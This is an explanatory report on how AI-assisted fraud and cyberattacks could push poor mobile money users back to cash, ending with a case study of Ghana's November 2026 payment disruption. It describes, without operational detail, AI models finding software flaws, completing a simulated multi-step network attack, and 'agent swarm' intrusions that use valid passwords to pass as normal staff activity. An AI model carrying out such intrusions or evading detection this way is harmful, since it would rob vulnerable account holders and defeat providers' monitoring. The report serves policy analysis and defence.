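# How AI-driven cyber incidents could set back digital financial inclusion

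## What is digital financial inclusion, and what would a setback look like?

Digital financial inclusion means that poor and previously excluded people have affordable digital accounts and use them to pay, save, borrow or receive money. Banks and other firms deliver these digital financial services by phone, card or internet. In low- and middle-income countries, most of the past decade's growth in account ownership came through mobile money. Customers hold a mobile money account with a phone company or payment firm and use it through a text menu or an app, without needing a bank account.

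Thieves and saboteurs can reach these accounts, and some now use AI. An AI-driven cyber incident is a fraud, break-in or disruption in which AI did a significant part of the attacker's work. If AI makes such incidents cheaper to carry out or more frequent, people who left cash a few years ago might go back to it. How much that would matter depends on what they would lose and what counts as going back.

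### How a mobile money wallet works

Kenya's M-PESA, which the phone company Safaricom launched in 2007, is the best-studied mobile money service. *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (Jack and Suri, 2014) reports that in M-PESA's early years, registering was much easier than opening a bank account. A customer needed a mobile phone and either a national identity card or a passport.

The customer then deposited cash with a mobile money agent, a shopkeeper or kiosk owner who converts cash into wallet balance and back. Many agents sold phones or airtime; others ran grocery stores, petrol stations or tailors' shops. She received the same value in electronic money, free of charge.

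To send money, she entered the recipient's phone number and the amount. The provider lowered her balance and raised the recipient's, and no cash moved. A transfer cost a flat 30 shillings, about 40 US cents, and she could send money to someone on a rival network or someone who had never registered. The recipient could exchange the balance for cash at any mobile money agent in the country, for a fee of 1 to 2 percent.

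Meanwhile the banknotes had gone to a bank. Safaricom deposited the cash that mobile money agents collected in trust accounts at three commercial banks. A customer's balance was therefore an entry in Safaricom's records, with pooled money in the banks behind it. It earned no interest, and the central bank capped it at 50,000 shillings, then about $670. (Fees and limits have changed since.)

This arrangement explains why attacks can hurt customers in such different ways. If a thief tricks a woman into revealing her secret code and transfers her money, the pooled deposits don't protect her, because the provider's records show an ordinary transfer. If the provider's computers or the phone network fail, her money is safe in the bank, but she cannot buy food with it. If someone tampers with the records themselves, the balances may no longer match the deposits.

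### How many people use it

The best count of people with accounts comes from the World Bank's Global Findex, which surveyed about 145,000 adults in 141 economies during 2024. *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75 percent of adults in low- and middle-income economies have an account, and that 900 million adults there use mobile money accounts. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 40 percent of adults had a mobile money account in 2024, up from 27 percent in 2021. The World Bank's *Digital technology is unlocking financial inclusion* reports that 1.3 billion adults worldwide still have no account.

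Saving has grown even faster than ownership. About 40 percent of adults in these economies saved in an account in 2024, 16 percentage points more than in 2021. The share who saved in a mobile money account doubled to 10 percent over the same period, according to the World Bank's *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025). In Sub-Saharan Africa, that share reached 23 percent.

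The GSMA, the trade body of mobile phone operators, counts accounts instead, using a yearly survey of providers supplemented with estimates. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) puts the total at 2.3 billion registered accounts in 2025, up 268 million from a year earlier, the largest annual rise on record. More than $2.1 trillion moved through them, in transactions that averaged about $17. Customers deposit and withdraw cash through mobile money agents, of whom 30 million were registered and 11 million were active in a given month.

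The 2.3 billion figure greatly overstates use because it counts every registered account, including unused ones, and one person may hold several. Only 593 million accounts (25.7 percent) had a transaction within 30 days, and 894 million had one within 90 days. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the GSMA lists 1.2 billion registered accounts, while Klapper and colleagues report that some 300 million adults own a mobile money account. Even allowing for the year between the two counts, that is more than three registered accounts per owner. The region's 341 million monthly active accounts are much closer to the number of owners.

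The survey also finds a much lower rate of inactivity. In India, 16 percent of account owners have no active account, but the average across other low- and middle-income economies is 4 percent. The survey and industry findings are compatible because the survey counts people, while the industry counts accounts. Someone who uses one wallet and has forgotten three others is an active user in the survey but adds three inactive accounts to the industry count.

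A large minority of mobile money users have no other formal account. Storchi cites a figure of nearly 190 million such adults in low- and middle-income countries in 2024. If they gave up mobile money, they would have no formal account.

### What poor households gain

The most careful evidence on benefits comes from Kenya and mostly concerns hard times. Jack and Suri surveyed a panel of households between late 2008 and early 2010, while the share using M-PESA rose from 43 to 70 percent. When households suffered an income shock, those without M-PESA cut consumption by 7 percent or more, while those with it showed no measurable fall.

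Mobile money users might have been better able to cope with shocks anyway. Jack and Suri therefore followed the same households over time, let the effect of a shock vary with each household's other characteristics, and repeated the comparison using nearness to mobile money agents instead of use. The number of agents grew fourfold between the survey rounds, and their spread did not track households' earlier ability to cope. The result held, and it was clearest in the poorer three-fifths of the sample.

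The protection came from relatives and friends. Before M-PESA, people sent money by hand or with a bus driver, over an average of 200 kilometres, with delays and a fair amount of theft. After a shock, M-PESA users were about 13 percentage points more likely than non-users to receive money, and it came from a wider circle of people. This protection needs a sender as well as a receiver, so if a son in the city abandons his wallet after losing money to a fraudster, his mother in the village loses some of her protection, even if she still trusts her own wallet.

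The long-run effect of mobile money on poverty is harder to establish. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) followed households first surveyed in 2008. It compared the 2014 living standards of households that had gained many mobile money agents within one kilometre by 2010 with those of households in the same area that had gained few. Among households headed by women, each additional agent nearby was associated with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in the chance of living on less than $1.25 a day. Gaining six agents rather than none, the difference between the upper and lower quartiles, was therefore associated with a fall of about 9 points, against a base of 43 percent for the whole sample. Scaled up nationally, the estimates imply that mobile money lifted at least 194,000 households, or 2 percent of the total, out of extreme poverty.

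Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, reject the 194,000 figure. They object that the study has no proper control group, lost a third of its households, and leaves out failed businesses and rising debt. They also argue that mobile money agents may have set up where people were already better off. This last objection is the weakest for the years studied, since Suri and Jack found no link between the early rollout and households' earlier circumstances. Their study does not address debt, however. The 194,000 figure is best treated as a contested estimate, with less support than the finding on shocks.

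The gains do not seem to be limited to M-PESA. The World Bank's slide deck *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025) reports that cash transfers by mobile phone in Niger strengthened women's bargaining power and raised spending on nutritious food.

### Four forms of setback

"Driven back to cash" could describe several kinds of behaviour, which differ in how much harm they do and how easy they are to notice. Uptake, meaning opening an account or using a service for the first time, could slow. Existing users could exit, meaning they stop using digital financial services altogether. They could stay but use the wallet less. Or they could keep receiving money by phone but withdraw all of it immediately, leaving no balance in the wallet.

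| Form of setback | What people do | Registered accounts | Accounts active within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower uptake | Fewer open a first account | Grow more slowly | Grow more slowly |
| Exit | Users stop altogether | No change unless providers close idle accounts | Fall |
| Reduced use | Users make fewer or smaller transactions | No change | No change while one transaction a month remains |
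| No balance | Users withdraw money as soon as it arrives | No change | No change |

Even when customers leave, the loss can go unnoticed in a growing market, because new customers replace them in the active count. Reduced use and empty wallets are even harder to see, and the total value of transactions is a poor check for them. For example, a hypothetical market trader receives $100 a month from her son, pays $60 of it to suppliers by phone, and withdraws the other $40 as she needs it. Together, these transactions add $200 to the industry's monthly total. After a scare, she withdraws the whole $100 on the day it arrives and pays her suppliers in cash. Her transactions still add $200 a month, and her account is still active.

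Something like this seems to have happened in Ghana, though the cause was a tax rather than crime. The government imposed a 1.5 percent levy on electronic transfers in May 2022, cut it to 1 percent the following January, and repealed it in April 2025. Storchi cites surveys in which Ghanaians reported using mobile money less, splitting their payments, and moving to untaxed channels. The total value of transactions kept rising, at least before adjusting for inflation. The GSMA campaigns against such taxes and so has an interest in showing that they do harm. The rising total runs against that interest, which makes it easier to believe.

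The ratio of cash withdrawn to cash paid in is a more sensitive measure. In December 2025, users worldwide withdrew $0.76 for every dollar they paid in, a ratio about 2 percent lower than a year before, so there was no general rush to withdraw money from wallets. The worldwide average could still hide a rush in one country or one group of users.

The four forms also threaten different benefits. A household that withdraws its money as soon as it arrives can still receive help in an emergency, so it keeps most of the benefit Jack and Suri measured, but it loses a place to save. That may be a large loss in Kenya and Uganda, where half of all adults saved with mobile money in 2024, though evidence that wallet savings reduce poverty is thin. Suri and Jack found higher savings where the number of mobile money agents had grown, but the result was not statistically significant after they corrected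 for the number of outcomes they tested. A household that exits loses both the savings and the emergency help.

### Three shocks and three kinds of trust

Few studies follow users after an attack known to involve AI, so the useful evidence comes from older frauds, outages and scandals that affected customers in the same way. Fraud is any theft by deception or unauthorised access, including scams, in which the thief tricks the victim into paying or revealing a secret. An outage is a period when customers cannot reach or move their money, whatever the cause. A scandal is public news that a provider, its staff or its owners lost, stole or misreported customers' money. One attack can cause all three if thieves break in, the provider shuts down its systems to stop them, and the public later learns that managers had ignored warnings.

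These older cases are a good guide only if customers react to the loss or service interruption and care little about the attacker's tools. That is plausible for victims, who seldom learn how the thief worked, but less certain for people who only hear the news, because reports of an AI attack may alarm them more than reports of a broken cable.

Fraud harms its victims one at a time, though many more people see the attempts. Klapper and colleagues found that nearly one in five phone owners in low- and middle-income economies had received a message from a stranger asking for money, but only a small share had paid. An outage cuts off every customer of a provider at once, and a scandal can frighten people who have lost nothing.

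The kind of setback depends partly on what people stop trusting. Trust in the provider is the belief that the company will keep the money safe and its records accurate. A customer who loses it can move to a competitor, if there is one, and digital financial inclusion suffers little. Trust in the system covers mobile money as a whole, including the phone network, the mobile money agents, the regulator, and the idea that a wallet balance is as good as cash. Someone who loses it has no reason to prefer another wallet and is likely to stop using mobile money. Trust in recourse is the expectation that when something goes wrong, the customer can complain, get an answer and recover the money. Someone without it may keep using the wallet for transfers but refuse to leave money in it overnight.

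Most account owners who pay shops in cash do not currently seem to do so out of distrust. Klapper and colleagues asked account owners who pay merchants only in cash for their main reason. Habit came first in every region, and 3 percent or fewer named distrust of digital payments. That is mildly reassuring, but only people who already had an account were asked, so the results leave out anyone who had not opened one because of distrust. Habit also makes it easy to return to cash, since these account owners never stopped using it in shops.

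Recourse for customers who lose money looks like the weak point. In Sub-Saharan Africa, only half of the mobile money account owners who had sent money to the wrong person got it back, even though the provider could identify the recipient and no thief was trying to hide the money.

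## How does AI change the attacks that reach poor users and their providers?

AI adds few new kinds of attack on digital money. It mostly makes existing kinds cheaper and faster, as Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note. Lower costs matter most for poor users and small providers, because many attacks on them used to be unprofitable.

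### Why small balances gave some protection

A thief can expect to profit from an attack when the amount they would take, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost of trying. Poor customers and small lenders had little to steal, which gave them some protection even when their defences were weak.

AI could remove that protection, according to *Financial inclusion's efficiency is now exposure*, in which New York University's Financial Access Initiative reports on a 2026 webinar. Breaking into a lender used to take skilled people, so attackers chose targets with large payoffs. With AI, one attacker can try the same attack on thousands of institutions at once. "No firm is too small," said Beni Chugh of Dvara Research, an Indian research group.

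The figures in this table are invented, to show how the argument works.

| Target | Haul if the attack works | Chance that it works | Expected haul | Cost without AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor customer, by phone scam | $20 | 1 in 200 | $0.10 | $0.25 | $0.02 |
| Better-off customer, by phone scam | $2,000 | 1 in 200 | $10 | $0.25 | $0.02 |
| Small lender, by break-in | $30,000 | 1 in 10 | $3,000 | $20,000 | $500 |
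| Large bank, by break-in | $10 million | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $1,000 |

Without AI, the thief profits only from attacking the better-off customer and the large bank. With AI, all four attacks are profitable. The amount a phone scam must take from each victim to break even falls from $50 to $4. Better persuasion alone would not make all four attacks profitable. If AI doubled the chance of success but each call still cost 25 cents, the thief would expect to steal 20 cents per call from the poor customer and would still lose money.

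Real customers never had as much protection as the example suggests. CGAP's *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance*, a 2026 working paper from a financial inclusion partnership at the World Bank, reports on national surveys from 2022 to 2025 in Rwanda, Tanzania, Uganda and Kenya. More than 60 percent of digital financial service users had received fraud attempts, and about one in seven in Kenya and Rwanda had lost money. One reason is that criminals already have very cheap human labour. CGAP cites an estimate that they have trafficked more than 220,000 people into scam centres in Southeast Asia.

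Small thefts also add up. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* describes a surge in SIM-swap fraud in Kenya. In this kind of fraud, which doesn't require AI, a thief persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. Fraudsters obtained more than 123,000 such cards and stole about $3.8 million from mobile wallets, or roughly $31 a card.

The change could be larger for small lenders, because break-ins took rarer skills, though they were not entirely safe before. Khiaonarong and Zheng (2026), in *The Rise of Cyber Events and Digital Fraud in the Financial Sector*, an IMF working paper, found that 87 percent of recorded incidents at banks and other lenders from 2014 to 2023 hit institutions other than the global giants. But there are only about thirty giants and many thousands of other lenders, so each giant faced far more recorded incidents than a typical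 small bank. That pattern fits the cost argument, although the database relies on press coverage, and giants attract more of it.

AI does not lower every cost of theft. A thief must still turn a stolen balance into cash, often through money mules, who pass stolen funds through their own accounts. If the thief in the example pays a mule $15 out of each $20, the expected haul from the poor customer drops to 2.5 cents, barely above the 2-cent cost of the AI call. Thieves who are short of mules will also save them for bigger thefts. Poor customers therefore keep some protection unless AI also makes it cheaper to move stolen money.

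### Scams, cloned voices and false identities

Before AI, scammers could cheaply text thousands of phones, but a person had to keep the conversation going with anyone who replied. AI can now do much of that work. INTERPOL reports that scammers use AI to write personalised lures, clone voices and invent testimonials. It also found that 97 percent of the countries it surveyed had seen mobile money fraud, but it does not estimate how much of that fraud involved AI.

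Language may have protected some of the poorest users. A scammer who speaks no Hausa has little chance with a villager who speaks nothing else, and an AI system fluent in Hausa would remove that barrier. There is little evidence that this has happened. INTERPOL describes French-language lures in Central and West Africa but doesn't link them to AI, and many poor villagers there do not speak French.

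A cloned voice can reach people who cannot read a text message. It could also exploit the family transfers that make mobile money valuable in a crisis, because real requests for money also come as urgent calls from relatives. The best-documented African case, in Uganda, involved video and a different kind of victim. A faked clip of a prominent public figure promoted a fraudulent investment scheme that took more than $2 million before the authorities stepped in. INTERPOL says that incidents involving such fakes rose sevenfold across Africa between the second and fourth quarters of 2024, a figure that comes from Smile ID, a company that sells identity checks.

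Criminals use false identities to get past a provider's checks on new customers. They mix a real person's details with invented ones and use AI to produce a matching face or document. According to INTERPOL, criminals have used such identities to open bank accounts, take out mobile loans and register SIM cards. In 2025 this fraud shifted towards Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania, where criminals found gaps in identity checks. Poor users can suffer even if nobody steals from them directly. Thieves can send stolen money to a false account without paying a mule, which weakens the remaining protection in the example above. A lender that loses money on loans to false identities may also charge real borrowers more.

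Most of the numbers for identity fraud come from companies that sell protection against it. CGAP cites one of them, Sumsub, for a 700 percent rise in attempts between 2022 and 2025. Sumsub's measure of losses rose much less over the same period, from 1.7 to 2.2 percent. Most of the new attempts may have failed, or Sumsub may have got better at spotting them. These companies see real attacks, but only on their own clients, and they benefit when banks are worried. CGAP's broader claim that AI has lowered the cost and skill that fraud requires also rests partly on vendors' reports.

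### Software flaws and shared suppliers

The evidence on software attacks is firmer because researchers can test what an AI model can do. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's skill at attacking computer systems. Adrian and colleagues report that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in an operating system for 27 years. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network without human help.

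These tests do not show how often criminals use such tools. For that, Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reported 89 percent more activity by AI-using attackers in 2025 than in 2024. It also found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network. CrowdStrike sells defences against these attackers, and its data may not be typical of microfinance lenders.

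Speed matters because attackers can combine small weaknesses. The Financial Access Initiative describes how AI can chain attacks, using access to one system to reach the next, for example from email to staff records to login codes to the bank account. A lender with a well-guarded payment system might still lose money through its email.

Custom-made software has offered some protection. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) gave two reasons why attacks had not yet become worse. The strongest tools were not widely available, and closed financial software is harder to attack than open-source code that anyone can read. The IMF expected both advantages to fade quickly. Adrian and colleagues agree that AI works less well against custom systems, but note that poorer countries often buy these systems from small vendors, who may be slow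 to fix flaws. AI can also work through old or specialised code that few human attackers understand. A small lender's unusual software may therefore take longer to break into, but also stay vulnerable longer once someone has found a way in.

Many providers also depend on the same suppliers or on each other. Buhle Goslar of the lender Lula told the webinar that in Sub-Saharan Africa a phone company, a bank and a financial technology firm often work together to offer cheaper loans. None of them can fully inspect the others' security. Khiaonarong and Zheng call outside vendors one of the more vulnerable links in banking and say that many leaks of bank customers' data begin at suppliers such as payment processors and marketing firms.

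Shared software also changes the sums in the table. Spending $20,000 to find a flaw loses money if the only target is one lender with an expected haul of $3,000. If a hundred lenders run the same program, the search costs $200 per lender. That was true before AI, but AI makes the search cheaper still. It also raises the chance that several providers fail on the same day, leaving customers with no working rival to switch to.

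### From a breach to a failed complaint

CGAP describes how a break-in can cause losses for people who never dealt with the attacker. Suppose thieves copy a lender's customer records and sell them to other criminals, who now know each customer's name, phone number and recent loans. One of them calls a customer and quotes her last repayment. He sounds like the lender, so she tells him her secret code.

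She complains, but the lender's systems may still be down, and the lender may no longer trust its records enough to check her story. CGAP also notes that when a customer has revealed a code, providers struggle to help her or trace the thief. INTERPOL reports that African banks that spot a suspicious transfer often cannot freeze the account or block a SIM swap without a court order, which can take weeks or months, far longer than a thief needs to withdraw the cash.

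AI can help criminals find ways into providers' systems, search stolen records for promising victims and make scam calls, but it does little to speed up court proceedings.

Investigators have rarely traced a single case all the way from data theft to fraud. Khiaonarong and Zheng mention that some countries reported bank incidents that may have begun with the theft of national registry data, which then appeared for sale. They also warn that their data cannot establish whether breaches cause fraud. INTERPOL describes a December 2024 breach at Namibia's national phone company that exposed about 500,000 records. It says criminals could have sold the stolen identities and used them to open fraudulent mobile money accounts, but it does not document that anyone did.

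### What the most-quoted figures count

A statistic often cited in discussions of AI and financial crime, that fraud using computers has nearly tripled, does not measure AI's effect. The Financial Access Initiative used it without dates in the notice for its April 2026 webinar. The figure comes from Khiaonarong and Zheng, who added up the cases that police and other authorities recorded over ten years, reaching about 2.5 million in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so almost all of the increase happened before criminals had easy access to AI that could write fluently. Khiaonarong and Zheng point to the pandemic and the growth of scam centres. Only 13 countries had reported enough data to show a ten-year trend, and too few of them were in Africa and the Middle East to draw conclusions about those regions.

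The other statistic, that AI played a part in 55 percent of African cybercrime, appears to measure the share of countries reporting AI use, not the share of crimes. In an August 2026 press release, INTERPOL (2026) said that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa." The full report says that 55 percent of cases involved AI, "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently." A single case cannot involve AI occasionally, so these look like answers from the 36 countries that completed the survey, of which 17 would be 47 percent and 3 would be 8 percent. If so, officials in about 20 countries said they saw AI in cybercrime at least occasionally, and officials in only three said they saw it often. That is useful as an impression from police forces.

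INTERPOL's loss figures offer a rough test of whether cheaper attacks are drawing in many poorer victims. Reported losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. INTERPOL attributes the rise in victims mainly to AI-assisted scams and automated deception. The average loss stayed at about $5,500, far more than most poor people keep in a wallet. It should have fallen if many of the new victims were poor. The test is weak because poor victims are less likely to report a theft to the police, but the figures give no sign that criminals had moved to smaller targets by 2025.

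### Who gets the defensive tools

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them before attackers exploit them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos for this purpose through Project Glasswing. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) describes the project as invitation-only access for a small group of American firms in technology, security, finance and open-source software. Members included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase.

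In June 2026, the Financial Access Initiative noted that microfinance institutions, America's community development lenders and financial technology firms with poor customers were not on the lists. Andrée Simon, who runs the microfinance group Finca International, said that microfinance institutions were "not even close" to affording basic modern technology, let alone advanced defences. The programme widened that month. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) reported an invitation to Fifth Third, but it is a regional American bank, very different from a village lender. OpenAI similarly offered vetted defenders a restricted version of its GPT-5.5 model for security work.

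Small lenders can benefit from Glasswing without being invited to join, because when a member repairs a flaw in an operating system or browser, everyone who installs the update gets the repair. This helps only those who update promptly, and Adrian and colleagues expect institutions in poorer countries to lag. The repairs also don't protect custom lending software that no member uses.

AI also makes fraud cheaper to catch. No provider could afford to have a person review every $17 transfer, but software can check each one for a fraction of a cent. CGAP selected 56 examples of measures against fraud from more than 120 because they showed some evidence of success, and most of the types it covers use AI. Banks use AI to detect unusual typing or spending, and India's central bank has developed a model that helps banks find mule accounts. Because of how CGAP chose them, the examples show what is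 possible but are weak evidence of typical results. CGAP also warns that aggressive controls can shut out honest customers.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on who can afford the tools. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, concluded in *A Mythos moment?* (2026) that AI strengthens both sides but that the costs may favour attackers. Small providers are also at a disadvantage because detection software learns from past fraud and each provider sees only its own. Nawrocki (2026), in *The IMF's Warning to Banks*, reports that the IMF has urged banks to share more data for this reason. Simon saw one advantage for microfinance, which is that lenders whose staff know their clients personally may be harder to fool than companies that do everything online. That is plausible for a village loan officer, but it does not help someone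 whose only account is a mobile wallet.

The threat of attack can cost poor customers money even when no attack happens. The Financial Access Initiative points out that as fraud rises, lenders spend more on computers and staff, and on proving to their funders that they are safe. Customers eventually pay for much of this spending.

### Why it is hard to attribute an incident to AI

Attribution means establishing who caused an incident and whether AI played a part. AI often leaves no trace in the result. A fluent scam message could come from a model or a person, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password looks much the same whether or not AI helped steal it. Adrian and colleagues note that most detected attacks now use no malicious software and move through authorised channels, which leaves investigators less to examine.

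Many investigators also lack the tools or knowledge to determine whether AI was involved in an attack. In INTERPOL's survey, 94 percent of agencies said they had too few tools for examining digital evidence, and only 22 percent of forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. Many victims never report attacks. INTERPOL's report also gives two causes for the Namibian breach, unpatched software in one passage and an administrative page left open to the internet in another. If the cause of a well-known breach is this uncertain, AI's role in lesser-known ones will be even harder to establish.

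Some people also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in attacks. A company that blames AI looks less careless than one that failed to update its software, security vendors can sell more products, and officials may find AI a persuasive argument for a larger budget. The evidence therefore deserves a close look when someone in authority blames AI, as Ghana's central bank governor did after the payment disruption of November 2026. People can also misreport demonstrations as real attacks. An INTERPOL report lists PromptLock, a program that uses AI to write its own malicious code, as an emerging strain of ransomware, but a later page says it remains an academic concept.

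Firm attribution usually requires evidence from the attacker's side, such as a seized computer or an AI company's records of how someone used its model. Companies can search those records if they know what to look for, but a criminal who runs a freely available model on his own machine leaves no such records.

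## What happened when cyberattacks hit Ghana's payment system in November 2026?

In the last week of November 2026, many people in Ghana could not send money from their bank accounts by phone. That Sunday the Bank of Ghana, the central bank, confirmed that cyberattacks had hit financial firms, and it cut the amounts people could move out of bank accounts and mobile money wallets. Its governor, Johnson Asiama, had already spoken of "agent swarm" attacks, in which many AI agents work together. This appears to be the first time a central bank governor has blamed AI agents for a national payment disruption. By 8 December the government had released no evidence showing whether he was right.

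### How the disruption unfolded

Accounts differ on when the disruption began. Greig's *Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions* (2026), written on Monday 30 November, describes week-long outages, which would put the first failures around 23 November. *Cyberattacks disrupt Ghana digital payment systems and bank transfers* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, implies a start nearer the 26th. The disruption was widespread by Friday 27 November, near the end of the month, when many employers pay salaries. GCB Bank, the country's biggest lender, lost its digital platform that day, according to *Ghana says banks hit by cyber attacks* (2026), an AFP story in New Vision.

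Several banks told customers on Saturday that they were carrying out maintenance or had a technical problem. The governor made his "agent swarm" remark at a bankers' dinner the same day, according to The New Statesman's *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026). That article is the only source for the date of the remark, but other outlets were repeating the phrase by Monday morning.

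The Bank of Ghana issued its written statement, *Recent Cyber Attacks and Service Disruptions*, on Sunday 29 November. Graphic Online's *Bank of Ghana confirms cyberattack on banks; temporarily limits daily digital withdrawals* gives the fullest account. The central bank confirmed attacks on "various sectors of the economy", including finance, and said it had no indication that anyone had compromised customers' deposits. It also announced the new limits on daily digital withdrawals and told banks to open for longer.

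On Monday President John Mahama ordered a task force to investigate, with a preliminary report due within seven days of its formation. According to allAfrica's *Prez Orders Probe Into Cyber-Attacks On Banks* (2026), the Cyber Security Authority, the government's security regulator, chairs the task force. Its other members include the police, the National Signals Bureau, the Bank of Ghana, the interbank payment company, the banks' association and the three main mobile money providers. The financial members know the systems best, but the task force must also look for failures of governance and control, some of which could be their own.

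Eight commercial banks had still not fully restored online banking by Thursday 3 December, though the others had. Communications minister Samuel Nartey George gave Parliament that count and announced six arrests, according to Citi Newsroom's *Eight banks yet to restore online services* (2026). He also denied that attackers had reached the Bank of Ghana's own systems.

The task force's seven-day deadline had passed by Monday 7 December without a published report. The task force was still finalising its work and was due to brief the president that day, according to MyJoyOnline's *Mahama to receive cyberattack probe update after seven-day deadline* (2026). Benjamin Madugu Avornyotse of the Cyber Security Authority conceded that long disruptions could damage public confidence, but argued that banks should finish their security checks before going back online.

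### What failed and what kept working

The table shows the state of each service around 29 November, based mostly on press accounts of the Bank of Ghana's statement. "Recommended" means the bank suggested using the service as an alternative, though the service may not have worked everywhere.

| Service | State around 29 November |
|---|---|
| Bank apps and internet banking | Failed at several banks |
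| Instant transfers between banks | Failed |
| Transfers between bank accounts and mobile money wallets | Failed |
| GhQR, the national code that customers scan to pay shops | Failed for some customers |
| Text menus (USSD) | Recommended, but other reports list them as disrupted |
| Mobile money wallets | Working, with lower daily limits |
| Mobile money agents | Recommended, with new daily and monthly limits |
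| GhanaPay, a wallet run by the banks | Recommended |
| Cash machines | Recommended |
| Bank branches | Open for longer hours |

The conflicting accounts of text menus matter because people with basic phones have no app to fall back on. The Bank of Ghana told customers to use these menus, but GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026) lists them among the disrupted services. Both could be true, because a bank's text menu connects to the bank's computers while a phone company's menu connects to the wallet, so the first could fail while the second worked. Neither account distinguishes between bank and phone company menus.

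Reports vary even more on how many banks were affected. Greig wrote of "dozens of banks" and named four. Graphic Online described trouble at three, including Stanbic, which Greig did not name. George counted eight, but included only commercial banks that had still not fully recovered on 3 December.

George told Parliament that GhIPSS, the company that runs Ghana's interbank payment links, had suspended all online banking services to contain the attack, according to Ghanaian Times' *6 arrested in connection with cyberattack* (2026). A bank could therefore lose its online services even if attackers hadn't broken into it. Attackers may have broken into far fewer banks than the number whose customers were cut off, but nobody has published either figure.

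This also means the defenders caused some of the outage themselves. That may well have been the right decision, since instant transfers are the quickest way to move stolen money out of reach. But customers could not tell a protective shutdown from a successful attack, and the banks did not explain the difference.

In August, three months before the attacks, the central bank's second deputy governor, Mrs Asante-Asiedu, warned that the links in Ghana's payment system made it "a single attractive target", as reported in Ghana News Agency's *BoG to strengthen cybersecurity support for smaller financial institutions* (2026). The same links let someone with a cheap phone and a wallet receive money from any bank, which is a large part of why poor people find wallets useful.

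### Was AI involved?

The claim that AI was involved rests mainly on statements by two central bank officials. GhanaWeb reported the governor's phrase as the Bank of Ghana's diagnosis of the disruption. It described attacks in which each AI agent handles one part of a break-in, shares what it learns with the others, and uses valid passwords and ordinary administrative tools to look like normal staff activity. This description is general and doesn't include anything investigators found in a Ghanaian bank.

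Elhanan Owureku Asare, the Bank of Ghana's head of fintech and innovation, also spoke of AI-driven attacks in a television interview on 3 December. He said some regulated firms had reported more than 200,000 attempts to enter their systems in a day, according to MyJoyOnline's *BoG says containing AI-powered cyberattacks remains the immediate priority* (2026). Attempts at that rate, a little over two a second, are automated but need not involve AI. A simple password-guessing program on one computer could have made as many twenty years ago.

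The shutdown by GhIPSS explains much of why several banks had trouble in the same few days, though the timing might also suggest many AI agents working in parallel. A weak point shared by several banks would also explain it without them, and one official step hints at such a flaw. The ministry told banks to add security measures against requests arriving through payment service providers and their sponsoring banks. These providers are smaller firms that connect to the payment system through a bank. If the attackers came in that way, they may have needed only one poorly guarded firm and some patience.

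Press accounts of the written statement, however, do not mention AI. These include reports by Graphic Online, AFP and Greig, and allAfrica's *BoG Restricts Momo, Bank Transactions Over Cyber Attacks* (2026). The central bank issued the statement the day after the governor's reported remark, so it could have repeated his explanation. This is weak evidence against AI involvement, because a central bank trying to calm the public has little reason to discuss the attackers' methods. Still, institutions tend to be more careful in written statements than in dinner speeches.

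Officials also disagreed about how much they knew. George told Parliament that the authorities "know what happened, who is behind it, how it happened" and offered to give details behind closed doors, according to allAfrica's *Govt Launches 'Operation Unified Shield' to Combat Cyberattacks* (2026). At about the same time, Asare told viewers that the country was fighting "that enemy that we don't know". Perhaps the Cyber Security Authority had not shared its findings with everyone at the central bank. Neither account deserves much weight until one is backed by evidence.

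The central bank also has an interest in the answer. Asare called the attacks part of a "global tech pandemic" for which no one yet has a solution, which makes Ghana's regulators and banks look unlucky rather than careless. But as Greig noted, the Cyber Security Authority's first response included a plan to enforce a 2020 law that requires critical firms to find and fix weaknesses continuously. That suggests the authority suspected some firms had not been doing so.

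AI involvement is therefore plausible but unproven. Criminals could certainly have used AI agents, given what the best models could do by late 2026, and nothing in the public record rules it out. The six arrests could settle the matter if police seized the suspects' computers. The press has begun to treat the claim as more certain without any visible new proof. On 1 December The New Statesman noted that the central bank had not confirmed the use of AI. By 6 December, The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026) was stating as fact that the attackers had used "agent swarms".

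No one seems to have asked Ghanaians whether talk of AI swarms frightened them more than talk of hackers would have.

### "System maintenance"

GCB Bank told customers that its digital services were down "due to system maintenance". Fidelity Bank called its trouble a technical problem and a "system downtime". In a notice that Graphic Online reprinted, Stanbic blamed ongoing maintenance for the loss of its mobile money services, but said its team was "actively investigating the issue". Banks plan maintenance in advance and don't normally need to investigate it. A day later the central bank announced cyberattacks, and noted in the same statement that some institutions had blamed maintenance and others technical problems.

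The notices may have been narrowly true, since a bank that takes its systems down to search for intruders could call that maintenance. The staff writing text messages on a Saturday may have known no more than their customers did. Managers may also have feared that the word "cyberattack" would start a rush to withdraw cash.

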